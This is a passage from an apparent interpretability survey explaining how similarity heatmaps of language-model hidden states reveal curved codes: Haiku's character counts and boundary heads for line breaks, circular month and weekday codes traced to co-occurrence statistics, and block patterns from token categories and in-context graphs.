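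The result depends on the target, which favours a smooth curve because its neighbouring vectors are similar. If all 150 target vectors were at right angles to each other, all the eigenvalues would be equal, and a mix of fast waves would approximate the target as well as a few slow ones. Making neighbours similar is reasonable for a count that is typically wrong by about five characters, but Gurnee and colleagues chose this target and did not derive it from the model's training.

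In the simulation, the curve bends more and the ringing is stronger when the zone of attraction between neighbouring points is narrower or there are more dimensions. The simulation sometimes settles into a poor arrangement, so its end state is at best a local optimum for the chosen forces. Neither construction proves that a rippled curve gives the most accurate line breaks. The measurements across layers fit this account of ringing, on which a narrower band should come with stronger side stripes.

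A single matrix can also move every point along the circle by the same number of steps, as with the original transformer's fixed encoding. This property is useful, and the simulated curves generally lack it. Haiku's curve comes close to having it, since pure sine and cosine waves explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components, although they cannot reproduce the widening ranges.

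### Comparing the count with the line width

Haiku stores the line width at the newline tokens, as a second count of the characters between one newline and the next. Some attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare this width with the current character count. A cross-similarity matrix makes the comparison visible:

1. The researchers trained a second set of 150 probes, one for each line width, so that each width has a vector, as each character count does.
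2. They first compared the two sets of vectors directly in the residual stream. Count i matched width i best, but the highest similarity was only about 0.25. The two codes therefore run in the same order but mostly in different directions.
3. They then multiplied the count vectors by a boundary head's query matrix and the width vectors by its key matrix, as the head does before it computes attention. The highest similarity rose to about 1, and the ridge moved off the diagonal, so that each count now matched a slightly larger width.
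4. As a control, they repeated the third step with a random head from the same layer. The matrix had almost no structure.

The control matters because any head could have preserved the weak ridge from the second step. But it is small, and computing the same matrix for every head in the layer would show how unusual the boundary heads are.

Because of the offset, the head attends to the previous newline when the current line is a little shorter than the full width. This works for any width, which would be impossible if both counts lay on straight lines. The score for count i and width k would then have the form (ai + b)(ck + d). For a fixed width, this rises or falls steadily with i, so it can't peak a few characters before the end of the line. On a circle, count i can have the angle ωi and width k the angle ωk. If the head's matrices rotate the count by a further ωε, the score becomes

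cos(ω(k - i - ε)),

which is highest when exactly ε characters remain, whatever the width. Haiku's curve has more frequencies than this single circle, which makes the peak sharper.

The ringing also appears in the head's scores, so some wrong combinations of count and width score above zero. The softmax, which turns scores into attention weights, largely suppresses them. If a head multiplies similarities by 10 before the softmax, a token with similarity 0.2 gets e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003, times the weight of a token with similarity 1.

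### Why Haiku needs several boundary heads

Boundary head 0, in Gurnee and colleagues' numbering, produces similar outputs when 5 characters remain and when 17 remain, so its output alone is ambiguous. This similarity would be expected if the head's response peaked near 11 and fell off on both sides. Other heads in the same layer have different offsets, so their responses peak elsewhere and can separate the two cases.

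Each head's output also changes most over a different part of the range of characters remaining. Head 0's output changes most between 0 and 10 and again between 15 and 20, head 1's between 10 and 20, and head 2's between 5 and 15. Each output alone lies almost on a straight line, but their sum is a curve on which the values are evenly spaced. Two principal components capture 92% of the variance in this code for the characters remaining. Haiku has several such groups of about three heads, in different layers.

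Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, which makes them easy to compare. On a graph with characters remaining on one axis and word length on the other, a straight line separates the words that fit from those that don't. Gurnee and colleagues fitted such a boundary to the averages and applied it to real text, where it ranked a random newline case above a random non-newline case 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from Haiku's uncertainty about the next word.

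### Interventions on the count

Two experiments test whether the model uses its representation of the character count, whereas most heatmaps in earlier sections show only that a pattern exists. In the first, Gurnee and colleagues removed the leading principal components of the count averages from the hidden states at one early layer. The loss rose sharply when the next token was a newline and hardly changed otherwise. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The removed subspace could also carry other information, but it would then be surprising for the loss to rise so much only at newlines.

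In the second experiment, on the "aluminum" passage, the researchers subtracted the average hidden state for the true count of 42 and added the average for another count. They did this at the last two tokens in three neighbouring early layers, giving the earlier token a count six lower to keep the two consistent. The substitution changed whether Haiku broke the line, even when it was limited to the six-dimensional subspace. Corresponding experiments on the two-dimensional code for the characters remaining also changed the newline prediction.

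These results are good evidence that Haiku uses the subspace to decide where to break lines. They don't establish that the ringing matters, because both experiments remove or replace the whole code. One could test this by moving the averages onto a smoother curve, such as a single circle, and measuring whether the line breaks become less accurate. The substituted averages also differ in the typical number of tokens since the newline, so the substitution experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of character count from that of token count.

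Another test changed the text instead of the hidden states. The string "@@" marks locations in git diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a program. Some of the heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attend to "@@". Inserting it into the "aluminum" passage without changing line lengths drew these heads' attention away and disrupted the newline prediction. The researchers then tried 180 two-character strings. Most lowered the newline's probability, originally 0.79, only moderately. The few that had a large effect were mostly strings common in code. The effect was larger for strings that drew more of the heads' attention.

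### What the heatmaps contributed

The heatmaps did not lead to the discovery. Gurnee and colleagues began with probes and interventions and made little progress because they had not separated the character count from the line width, did not expect the width to be stored only at newlines, and assumed that each quantity lay along a single direction.

The main advance came from an attribution graph, which shows which features increase or decrease the activity of others on the way to one prediction. For the newline after "called", the graph included features for the width of the previous line and for the position in the current one. The most important pair in the boundary head's attention was a feature for previous lines of 40 to 60 characters and one for current counts of 35 to 50. Several count features were often active at once with different strengths, which suggested that they were pieces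 of a continuous curve. The features' roles became clear only when the researchers tested them on text with known line widths.

They knew which values to put in the rows of a matrix only after this. A heatmap ordered by token position would at best have shown stripes about one line apart, which could have many explanations. Once the rows were character counts, the similarity matrices showed the ringing and its link to the small number of dimensions. The cross-similarity matrices showed what each boundary head compares and at what offset, which would have been hard to see from a list of features.

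The study covers one model, whose weights are not public, and one task, chosen partly because the model does it well. Gurnee and colleagues did not determine how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines or how it handles documents where the line width changes.

### The same code in open models

The closest match to the heatmaps comes from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, gave the model passages containing random strings of equal length, between 5 and 49 characters, from which it could infer where the last string should end. Three heads in layer 18 compare the position in the current string with the length of an earlier one. Dunefsky and colleagues centred these heads' actual queries and keys and plotted their cross-similarities. The ridge ran roughly along the diagonal for two heads and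 was skewed for the third, with early positions matching longer lengths. In all three plots, similarity fell away from the ridge and then rose slightly towards the corners, as expected from ringing.

In another experiment, Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the hidden states at the closing marks of the earlier strings with those from a passage with shorter strings. The model tended to end the new string at about the shorter length. The length code also seems to be shared between tasks. Keys from requests for a sentence of a given number of words matched keys from the random strings along a nearly straight ridge, whose slope acts as a conversion rate between words and characters. Two of the three researchers also worked on the Haiku study, so this is not an independent replication, but the model and tasks differ.

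T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the line-break task on a wider range of models, using 1,000 web documents with lines of up to 150 characters. The table gives the share of line breaks each model predicted correctly, the R² of a linear probe for the count at its best layer, and the variance in the count averages that three principal components capture.

| Model | Correct line breaks | Probe R² | Variance in three components |
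|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (all sizes) | 0.36 | 78.8% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.87 | 93.9% |

Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since Pythia-410m far outperforms the largest GPT-2. T-Tech suspects they come from the training data. A probe reads the character count about equally well from both Pythia models, but the larger one predicts far more line breaks correctly, so a readable count is not enough for predicting line breaks well.

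The count was easiest to read between layers 3 and 18, later than in Haiku. The curves were also simpler, since three components were enough for most models and Haiku's averages needed six. We should therefore expect less ringing in these models' heatmaps, but T-Tech used probes and PCA and did not test this.

In the stronger models, the curve made one turn in about 155 characters, close to the 150-character range that T-Tech had chosen. The choice of range may explain the match, because the leading components of a smoothly changing list often turn about once over the list, whatever its length. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. They fitted a helix with the same period to hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B. It explained 69% of the variance for counts from 20 to 150 but only 18% for counts from 20 to 300, because the curve did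 not make a second turn in the helix's three dimensions.

Todd and colleagues added the causal tests that T-Tech's study lacked. Removing the three leading components of the count averages in layer 5 raised the average line-break error at a width of 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, whereas removing three random directions had no effect. Removing the three directions their probes used to read the count had little effect up to a width of 150. The model may therefore rely on different directions from those a probe uses to read the same quantity.

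They then tested whether a cleaner curve would improve the model. They trained small additions to the first six layers to move the average hidden state for each count towards a perfect helix, without any training on line breaks. The average error over widths up to 300 fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on line breaks. But copying just the cleaner helix into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9, so most of the improvement came from other changes that the training caused. Training the hidden states to give the correct count through a linear probe, with no helix as a target, reduced the error to 7.9. For this task, a more accurate count seems to matter much more than the exact shape of the curve.

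## Months, years and US states

Researchers studying line breaks in Haiku first had to find out which quantity to use for the rows of their matrices. For months or years, the order is already known, and the open question is where the pattern in the heatmap comes from. Karkada and colleagues trace it to how often words appear near each other in ordinary text.

### Predicted, learned and observed matrices

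Karkada and colleagues plot three Gram matrices for the months and three for the years from 1700 to 2020. In each set, one matrix is predicted from word counts in Wikipedia. Another comes from word embeddings trained on the same text, which give each word one vector whatever its context. The third comes from the last-token hidden states of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google, for prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and "In the year 1776".

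The three month matrices look similar, with the bright band and corners of a circulant matrix. The year matrices have the band without the bright corners. Gemma's year matrix also has bright stripes away from the diagonal, which come from tokenization rather than time. Gemma splits a year into single digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 end in the same tokens and have similar hidden states. A reader who doesn't know this could easily mistake the stripes for evidence that the model encodes decades or centuries.

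The month matrices are centred, but the year matrices are not. In a circulant matrix, every row has the same mean, so centring subtracts the same number from every cell. In the year matrices, it would subtract different amounts from different cells and break the Toeplitz pattern.

### From word counts to sine waves

The argument for the months has four steps:

1. Count how often each pair of words occurs within 16 words of each other, giving closer pairs more weight. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of the pair i and j, and let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be the probabilities of the single words. The normalised co-occurrence is Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ - PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)). This is 0 for words that occur together as often as chance predicts, and 0.67 for words that do so twice as often.
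2. Methods such as word2vec adjust the word vectors until their inner products approximate M. The best approximation in d dimensions consists of the d leading eigenvectors of M, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. With enough dimensions, the Gram matrix of the twelve month vectors equals the month block of M.
3. Suppose that the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the interval between them, so that January and February have the same value as November and December. The month block is then circulant.
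4. The eigenvectors of a symmetric circulant matrix are sines and cosines, so the months' coordinates on each principal component follow a wave with a whole number of cycles per year. The two waves with one cycle place the months on a circle.

Step 2 requires M to have no negative eigenvalues, but in Wikipedia about half of them are negative. The embeddings then reproduce a version of M with those eigenvalues made positive. The month block of this version is also close to circulant, so the waves remain. However, the predictions match the relative sizes of the waves but usually miss their absolute scale.

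The assumption in step 3 also holds in a much smaller collection of text. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) used 17 million words of Wikipedia and replaced each month-month entry with the average of all entries with the same interval. These averages explained 87% of the variation in the entries. The predicted positions of the months on the first four components had an average cosine of 0.96 with the actual positions, compared with 0.35 after shuffling the labels.

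Storan and colleagues extend the argument to other symmetries. In 371 chorales by Bach, the co-occurrence of two chords stays roughly the same if both are transposed or inverted. Given this symmetry, the theory places the twelve major and twelve minor chords on interleaved circles, and the predictions matched the chord embeddings with a cosine of 0.98. The cosine was only 0.55 for stars and other celestial objects, using word counts from four astronomy books.

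### The size of each wave

In Wikipedia, the co-occurrence of two months falls off roughly exponentially with the interval. Karkada and colleagues place the year on a line from -1 to 1, so that it has length 2, and write the co-occurrence at interval x as

C(x) = Σ exp(-|x + 2m|/σ),

where m runs over all whole numbers and σ sets the width of the band. The sum is needed because "April" near "January" may refer to the same year, the year before or the year after. If k is the wave's frequency, its amplitude for a long list of closely spaced words is

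a = √(2σ / (1 + σ²k²)).

For a closed cycle, k = πn, where n is the number of cycles per year. The same formula gives the amplitudes for an open-ended list, but the allowed frequencies are different. Components alternate between sines, which satisfy tan k = -σk, and shifted cosines, which satisfy tan k = k/(1 + σ(1 + σ)k²). The table gives the first four components for σ = 0.5, which is a quarter of the list's length, or three months for a year.

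| Component | Closed: cycles over the list | Closed: amplitude | Open: cycles over the list | Open: amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.54 | 1.11 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.30 | 1.62 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.30 | 2.06 | 0.29 |

Plotting the first two components gives a circle for the closed list and a horseshoe for the open one. Slow waves have the largest amplitudes in both cases, which is why the two-dimensional plots look smooth.

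In an exact calculation for twelve months with the same width, the first pair accounts for 56% of the variance and the second pair for 19%. A flat plot of the month circle would therefore leave out 44% of the variance. In three dimensions, the second frequency bends the circle into a saddle.

With all frequencies present, the centred similarity is 0.47 for neighbouring months, 0.10 for months two apart and -0.43 for months six apart. It keeps falling as the gap grows to six months, so this kind of co-occurrence does not produce ringing by itself. Keeping only the first two pairs would produce faint ringing, with a similarity of -0.52 at five months and -0.49 at six.

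The years around the two world wars deviate from the prediction. Wikipedia has so many articles about them that their co-occurrence depends on more than the number of years between them, and the curve of embeddings has kinks at those years.

Karkada and colleagues also use the waves to explain why a linear probe can read a date from a curved representation. The probe adds up sine waves to approximate a straight line. For a long closed list, one frequency gives an R² of 0.61, two give 0.76 and three give 0.83. A linear probe can therefore succeed even when the representation is curved, as it did for Haiku's character count.

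### Forty-eight states on a map

The 48 contiguous US states have positions in two dimensions, so no ordering of the rows can put all neighbours next to each other, and even a perfect geographic code would look untidy in a heatmap. Karkada and colleagues show the state matrices but rely mainly on the leading eigenvectors. They draw each eigenvector on a map by colouring each state according to its entry.

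For the prediction, they set the co-occurrence of two states to 10 exp(-d/20), where d is roughly the distance between their centres in degrees of latitude. They chose both constants by eye. They computed the eigenvectors numerically because the states don't form a regular grid. The leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the country. Similar patterns appear in Wikipedia word embeddings, in Google's text-embedding model EmbeddingGemma and in Gemma 2 2B.

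The observed matrices contain information about the states besides location, which is easier to see there than in the maps. In Gemma, the strongest component separates states whose names have two tokens, such as New York and West Virginia, from the rest. Karkada and colleagues left this component out of the maps, which is reasonable for testing whether geography is present. However, the maps therefore omit the largest source of variation in Gemma's state matrix, which is how the names are split into tokens. The comparison is also visual, so it does not measure how much of each matrix is explained by geographic distance.

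### Removing the months' own statistics

The months still formed a circle in the right order after Karkada and colleagues removed the month-month statistics from M, although the theory seems to imply that this would make the circle disappear. They set every month-month entry to 0, the value expected by chance, then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings from the whole matrix, which covers the 25,000 most common words. The months' Gram matrix closely resembled the statistics they had removed.

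Their explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" occurs more often near "August". "January" and "February" occur near such words at similar rates, so their vectors end up similar even if the two months never appear together.

A simple example shows why the number of seasonal words matters. Suppose every word has the value +1 (winter) or -1 (summer), and each entry of M is the product of two words' values. The leading eigenvector then separates winter from summer, and two winter months have inner product 1. Now set all the entries between the twelve months to 0. The leading eigenvector still gives two winter months an inner product of 0.82 if there are 100 other seasonal words, and 0.42 if there are ten. The effect depends on keeping fewer dimensions than the full matrix has, because rebuilding M from all its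 eigenvectors would restore the zeros.

In a more general model, each word has a season in which it is most common. The leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, but the removal always changes the same 144 entries. With a large vocabulary, the change is too small to disturb the leading eigenvectors.

Karkada and colleagues checked this with much smaller matrices. The twelve months and ten highly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle without any month-month statistics, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. As they added more seasonal words, the error fell roughly with the square root of their number, and it was lower than with randomly chosen words. The seasonal words unsurprisingly helped, since they had been picked by comparing their embeddings with those of the months, but it is more informative that so few were needed.

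The experiment implies that the similarity between January and February in a heatmap of months can come entirely from words outside the matrix, so a bright cell for the pair need not mean that the two words often occur together.

### "May", and the step to language models

Karkada and colleagues converted all text to lower case, so in their word embeddings the month "May" shares a vector with the verb. This vector lies away from the circle of months, and they left it out when they computed the principal components. Language models can use context to separate the two meanings. When the prompt was only the name of a month, "May" was out of place in every layer, but when the name followed "The month of the year is", the distortion shrank from layer to layer.

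The theory's proofs apply only to word embeddings, so they do not cover language models. They also assume an approximation of word2vec, a regular co-occurrence pattern and enough dimensions. The evidence for language models is that their matrices and principal components resemble the theory's predictions. Karkada and colleagues also cite research in which language models learned pairwise statistics before more complex ones, which makes a common cause plausible.

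The circle is weak evidence for that cause. Any vectors whose similarity depends only on the interval around a cycle have sinusoidal components, whatever produced the similarity. Storan and colleagues found that the activations of ChordBERT, a transformer trained on chord sequences, matched the predicted geometry with a cosine of 0.91, but they derived this prediction from the activations' own Gram matrix instead of from chord counts. The match supports the symmetry but doesn't show what produced it. A stronger test would be to train a language model on text with altered seasonal statistics and check whether its similarity matrix for months changes as predicted. Karkada and colleagues altered the statistics only for word embeddings.

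### Whether models compute with the circle

Researchers had found circles in language models before this theory existed. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) took sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, grouped the learned directions by cosine similarity and rebuilt the hidden states from one group at a time. For some groups, weekdays or months formed a circle in calendar order when the rebuilt states were plotted on their principal components.

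On questions such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also represents weekdays and months in circles but got only 8 and 10 right, so a circular pattern in a heatmap does not imply that a model can calculate with dates.

To test whether Mistral and Llama use the circle, Engels and colleagues changed the hidden state of the day or month in the question. They moved its position on the circle to that of another day or month and replaced everything else in the hidden state with the average over all questions. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as inserting the whole hidden state from a question about the other day or month. In Mistral, they also tried positions inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the angle.

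These interventions show that later layers use the circle to identify the day or month in the question, but they don't show how the model adds the interval. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B answers "six months after August" by treating August as 8, computing 6 + 8 = 14, and converting 14 to February, rather than by rotating the vector half a turn.

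Three experiments support this account:

- **Swapping between tasks.** Feucht and colleagues copied the part of the hidden state that holds the result from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, and the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the opposite direction made it answer 14. The copied information also distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September.
- **Looking for the circle.** The model combines the month and the interval at the last token in layer 18, but a circle for the answer appears there reliably only from layers 22 to 25. The circle for the month in the question is present at an earlier token throughout.
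- **Removing neurons.** Just 28 neurons in layer 18 do most of the work for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Switching them off lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the layer's other feed-forward neurons lowered it only to 86%.

The neurons represent the sum with waves of period 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A similarity matrix of the last token's hidden states in layer 18, ordered by sum, should therefore have stripes ten steps apart instead of twelve, if these waves account for enough of the hidden state. Feucht and colleagues did not plot this matrix. They studied one model and only questions that involve adding, so the circle might still matter more in other models or tasks.

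### Distances along the curve

The cells near the diagonal of a similarity matrix may be more informative about distance than those far from it. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) prove a theorem about vectors of length one on a curve. If the cosine similarity of vectors for nearby values, such as two dates in the same week, is a smooth, decreasing function of the squared distance between those values, then the length of any stretch of the curve is proportional to the distance it covers in the underlying quantity. This holds for almost any pattern of similarity between distant values.

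Modell and colleagues embedded the 365 dates of the year with an OpenAI text-embedding model and estimated distance along the curve by taking short steps between neighbouring vectors. These estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with calendar distance, even though cosine similarity did not match the calendar for dates far apart.

In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century were in almost perfect order but unevenly spaced, with recent years farther apart. Replacing each year with the logarithm of 2019 minus the year gave a correlation of 0.99. On that scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the one from 1900 to 1910. In a heatmap, the band would narrow towards recent years, which conflicts with Karkada and colleagues' assumption that only the interval matters. Modell and colleagues adopted the logarithm after equal spacing failed, so the logarithm needs to be tested on other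 models.

The two theories also differ for very short intervals. With an exactly exponential fall-off, the squared distance between two vectors shrinks in proportion to the interval, whereas the theorem requires it to shrink in proportion to the square of the interval. Real embeddings may approximately satisfy both, because a limited number of waves rounds off the sharp peak of the exponential.

### Seven points or a continuous ring

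A curve through the seven weekdays includes points between Monday and Tuesday, which Engels and colleagues suggested represent time of day. In Mistral, phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the hidden state towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) repeated the test in Llama-3.1-8B with 22 clock times. The hidden states moved in the expected directions, but by at most 6.3°, whereas neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all the variation between clock times lay outside the plane of the circle. Moving the hidden state along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted, but moving it along the difference between late and early times changed the prediction by one to two hours.

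Gupta and colleagues also moved the hidden state around the circle in equal steps at layer 2. The output changed little near each weekday and quickly between weekdays. The same steps at layer 28 produced a smoother change. Hidden states from ordinary web text clustered around the seven days, with none in the gaps between them.

The model seems to represent weekdays as seven separate states arranged in a circle. A seven-by-seven similarity matrix cannot show that the states are separate, because it contains only the angles between the seven points and would be the same if the model also used the space between them.

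## Blocks from token categories, token slots and graphs in the prompt

Some heatmaps reflect groups more than order. GPT-2's text parts, for example, form bright squares for each document. The groups depend on how the analyst builds the matrix and on what the text repeats.

### Token slots in an addition model

In *Breaking Symmetry When Training Transformers*, Zuo and Guerzhoy (2024) trained small six-layer transformers on three-digit sums such as "123+456=". They wanted to know whether information about a token stays in that token's slot (the column of hidden states above it) as the information passes through the layers.

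Their heatmap resembles a similarity matrix but has far more rows, because they laid all the hidden states of one layer end to end and compared every number with every other. If eight tokens have hidden states of 384 numbers each, the heatmap has 3,072 rows, whereas a position-by-position matrix has eight. Each cell holds the absolute value of the correlation between two numbers, computed across many inputs. For example, the cell for coordinate 5 of token 2 and coordinate 80 of token 6 shows how strongly those two numbers vary together from one sum to the next.

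Cosine similarity and correlation matrices can give opposite results. If slot 2 holds (x, 0) and slot 6 holds (0, x), where x depends on one of the digits, the cosine similarity of the slots is 0 in every sum, but the two copies of x have a correlation of 1. If both slots instead hold the same fixed vector plus a little independent noise, the cosine similarity is close to 1 and the correlations are close to 0. Correlation reveals shared information even when the slots store it in different directions, which cosine similarity can miss.

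The heatmaps have blocks along the diagonal because numbers in the same hidden state tend to vary together. Some also have blocks away from the diagonal, which Zuo and Guerzhoy interpret as a sign that the model has moved information about a token to a different slot. These blocks became more pronounced when Zuo and Guerzhoy removed residual connections, which add a module's input to its output, from the first one or two layers. This suggests to them that residual connections help keep a token's information in its own slot.

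The same change would occur if attention copied information into later slots while the original stayed where it was. An example is the running-average model from the section on transformers without position encodings, with independent random token vectors. Without residual connections, slots 4 and 8 each contain only the average of the token vectors up to that slot, and their matching coordinates have a correlation of √(4/8) ≈ 0.71. With a residual connection, each slot also contains its own token's vector, and the correlation falls to 0.16. Removing the connection therefore brightens the off-diagonal blocks because each slot retains less of its own token.

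The models with residual connections removed also learned the task less well. Without position encodings, the model with all its residual connections averaged 99.6% accuracy over five runs, while runs with none in the first two layers ranged from 10% to 80%. Zuo and Guerzhoy say they have no definitive evidence that residual connections preserve position information.

### Two symbols and a smooth position code

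Token categories can produce blocks even when position varies smoothly. In *Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Huang, Jackson and Lee (2026) studied a transformer trained on Dyck words, which are sequences with equally many 1s and 0s in which no initial stretch has more 0s than 1s, like correctly nested brackets. The model learned the zeta map, a known rule that turns each Dyck word into another of the same length, here 26 symbols. Its encoder has one layer and one attention head, and it reads the whole input without a causal mask. Each input vector is the sum of a learned vector for the symbol and a learned vector for the position.

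The encoder's attention maps contained recurring blocks. Huang and colleagues suggest that nearby positions have similar position vectors, and that much of the remaining variation therefore depends on whether a symbol is 1 or 0. Their figures include attention maps and PCA plots of the position vectors but no similarity matrices, though we can derive what a similarity matrix of such inputs would look like.

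Suppose that the symbol part makes up a share w of every vector's squared length and the position part makes up the rest. Let the vectors for 1 and 0 be at right angles to each other and to all the position vectors, and let c(m) be the similarity of position vectors m steps apart. Then

S(i, j) = (1 - w) c(i - j) + w if the symbols match, and (1 - w) c(i - j) if they don't.

For the word 110100, with w = 0.5 and c falling from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.2, this gives:

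| | 1 (1st) | 1 (2nd) | 0 (3rd) | 1 (4th) | 0 (5th) | 0 (6th) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1st) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 (2nd) | 0.9 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0 (3rd) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 1 (4th) | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0 (5th) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0 (6th) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1 |

The result is an irregular checkerboard that fades away from the diagonal. Sorting the rows and columns by symbol separates the two parts:

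| | 1 (1st) | 1 (2nd) | 1 (4th) | 0 (3rd) | 0 (5th) | 0 (6th) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1st) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 (2nd) | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1 (4th) | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0 (3rd) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 0 (5th) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0 (6th) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |

There are now two bright blocks, each with its own band. The gradient inside each block comes from position and would be missing if the vectors encoded only the symbol. With w = 0.2, the blocks would be hard to see, because two different symbols next to each other would have a similarity of 0.64, while the matching symbols furthest apart would have a similarity of only 0.52.

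Sorting can't fully separate symbol from position in Dyck words. The kth 1 always precedes the kth 0, so the 1s come earlier on average. In the extreme case of thirteen 1s followed by thirteen 0s, sorting changes nothing, and a position code that changed abruptly in the middle would give similar blocks. Averaging over many words doesn't help much, since every word starts with 1 and ends with 0. The simplest remedy is to compare the learned position vectors directly, because they contain no symbols.

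An attention map of the same vectors can look different from their similarity matrix. For example, the head's learned matrices could make 1s attend mainly to 0s, which would put the bright blocks off the diagonal. The derivation covers only the encoder's input. After the encoder layer, a linear probe recovered the level (the number of 1s minus the number of 0s so far) with 84% accuracy, so a heatmap of the output might also have structure that appears only when the rows are sorted by level.

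### A graph that exists only in the prompt

The categories in Dyck words are visible in the text, whereas Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, looked for structure that the model has to infer. They placed unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a 4-by-4 grid and generated a text by walking from each word to a random neighbour. They also used a hexagonal lattice of 30 words, and a ring of ten words for which the text consisted of random neighbouring pairs. The main model was Llama-3.1-8B, and four others from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families gave similar results.

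At several points in the text, Park and colleagues averaged each word's hidden states over the latest 50 tokens. With enough context, the averages formed a grid or a ring when projected onto their first two principal components. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) replicated the experiment with 1,400 tokens. After roughly 1,000 tokens, Llama gave about 90% of its probability to valid next words.

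Park and colleagues show PCA plots and curves rather than pairwise matrices, but their main measure, the Dirichlet energy, is closely related to a similarity matrix. It is the sum of the squared distances between the average vectors of words that are neighbours in the graph. If these averages have length 1, each squared distance is 2 - 2S(i, j), so the energy is low when the cells for neighbouring words are bright. The other cells don't affect the energy, and it would be zero if every word had the same vector. Park and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on standardised vectors, with similar but noisier results. In both versions, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. They concluded that the model first reorganises its representations, which then lets it predict valid words.

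Familiar words also kept their usual arrangement. When the ring was made of weekdays in shuffled order, the first two components still showed the normal week, and the third and fourth showed the new ring. A heatmap with the days in either order would mix the two patterns.

### Averaging neighbours produces the same plot

Arditi offers a simpler explanation, based on the previous-token heads described in the section on GPT-2. These heads copy information about the previous token into each token's hidden state. In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour, so a word's average hidden state contains its own vector plus a mixture of its neighbours' vectors. Arditi gave 16 grid words random vectors, then added to each word's vector the mean of its neighbours' vectors. This step alone produced a grid in the PCA plot.

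A similarity matrix can show what the plot leaves out. Applying the same step to a ring of ten words, with random vectors at right angles, and then centring gives these similarities:

| Steps apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours added | 1 | 0.55 | -0.14 | -0.36 | -0.36 | -0.36 |
| Even points on a circle | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | -0.31 | -0.81 | -1 |

A plot of the first two components is a perfect circle in both cases, but with added neighbours it omits 40% of the variance. The heatmap would show that similarity depends on distance only for words one or two steps apart and is the same at all longer distances. Adding neighbours again would widen the band, so a broad band in a real model would not rule out this explanation.

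*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) uses all the pairs to calculate a distance correlation, which compares distances between hidden states with distances on the grid or line. The correlation rose with context in Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models, although in some cases the structure later degraded. However, a high value is weak evidence of a map, because by my calculation for the ring above, adding neighbours once already gives a distance correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.97 for the circle.

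### Whether the model uses the geometry

Previous-token heads also take part in induction circuits, which continue a text by recalling what followed an earlier copy of the current word. That is enough to solve this task, because every earlier successor is a valid one. Arditi switched off different sets of heads:

| Heads switched off | Probability on valid words | Grid in the PCA plot |
|---|---|---|
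| None | about 0.90 | clear |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | – |
| 32 strongest induction heads | about 0.40 | preserved |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | about 0.30 | disrupted |

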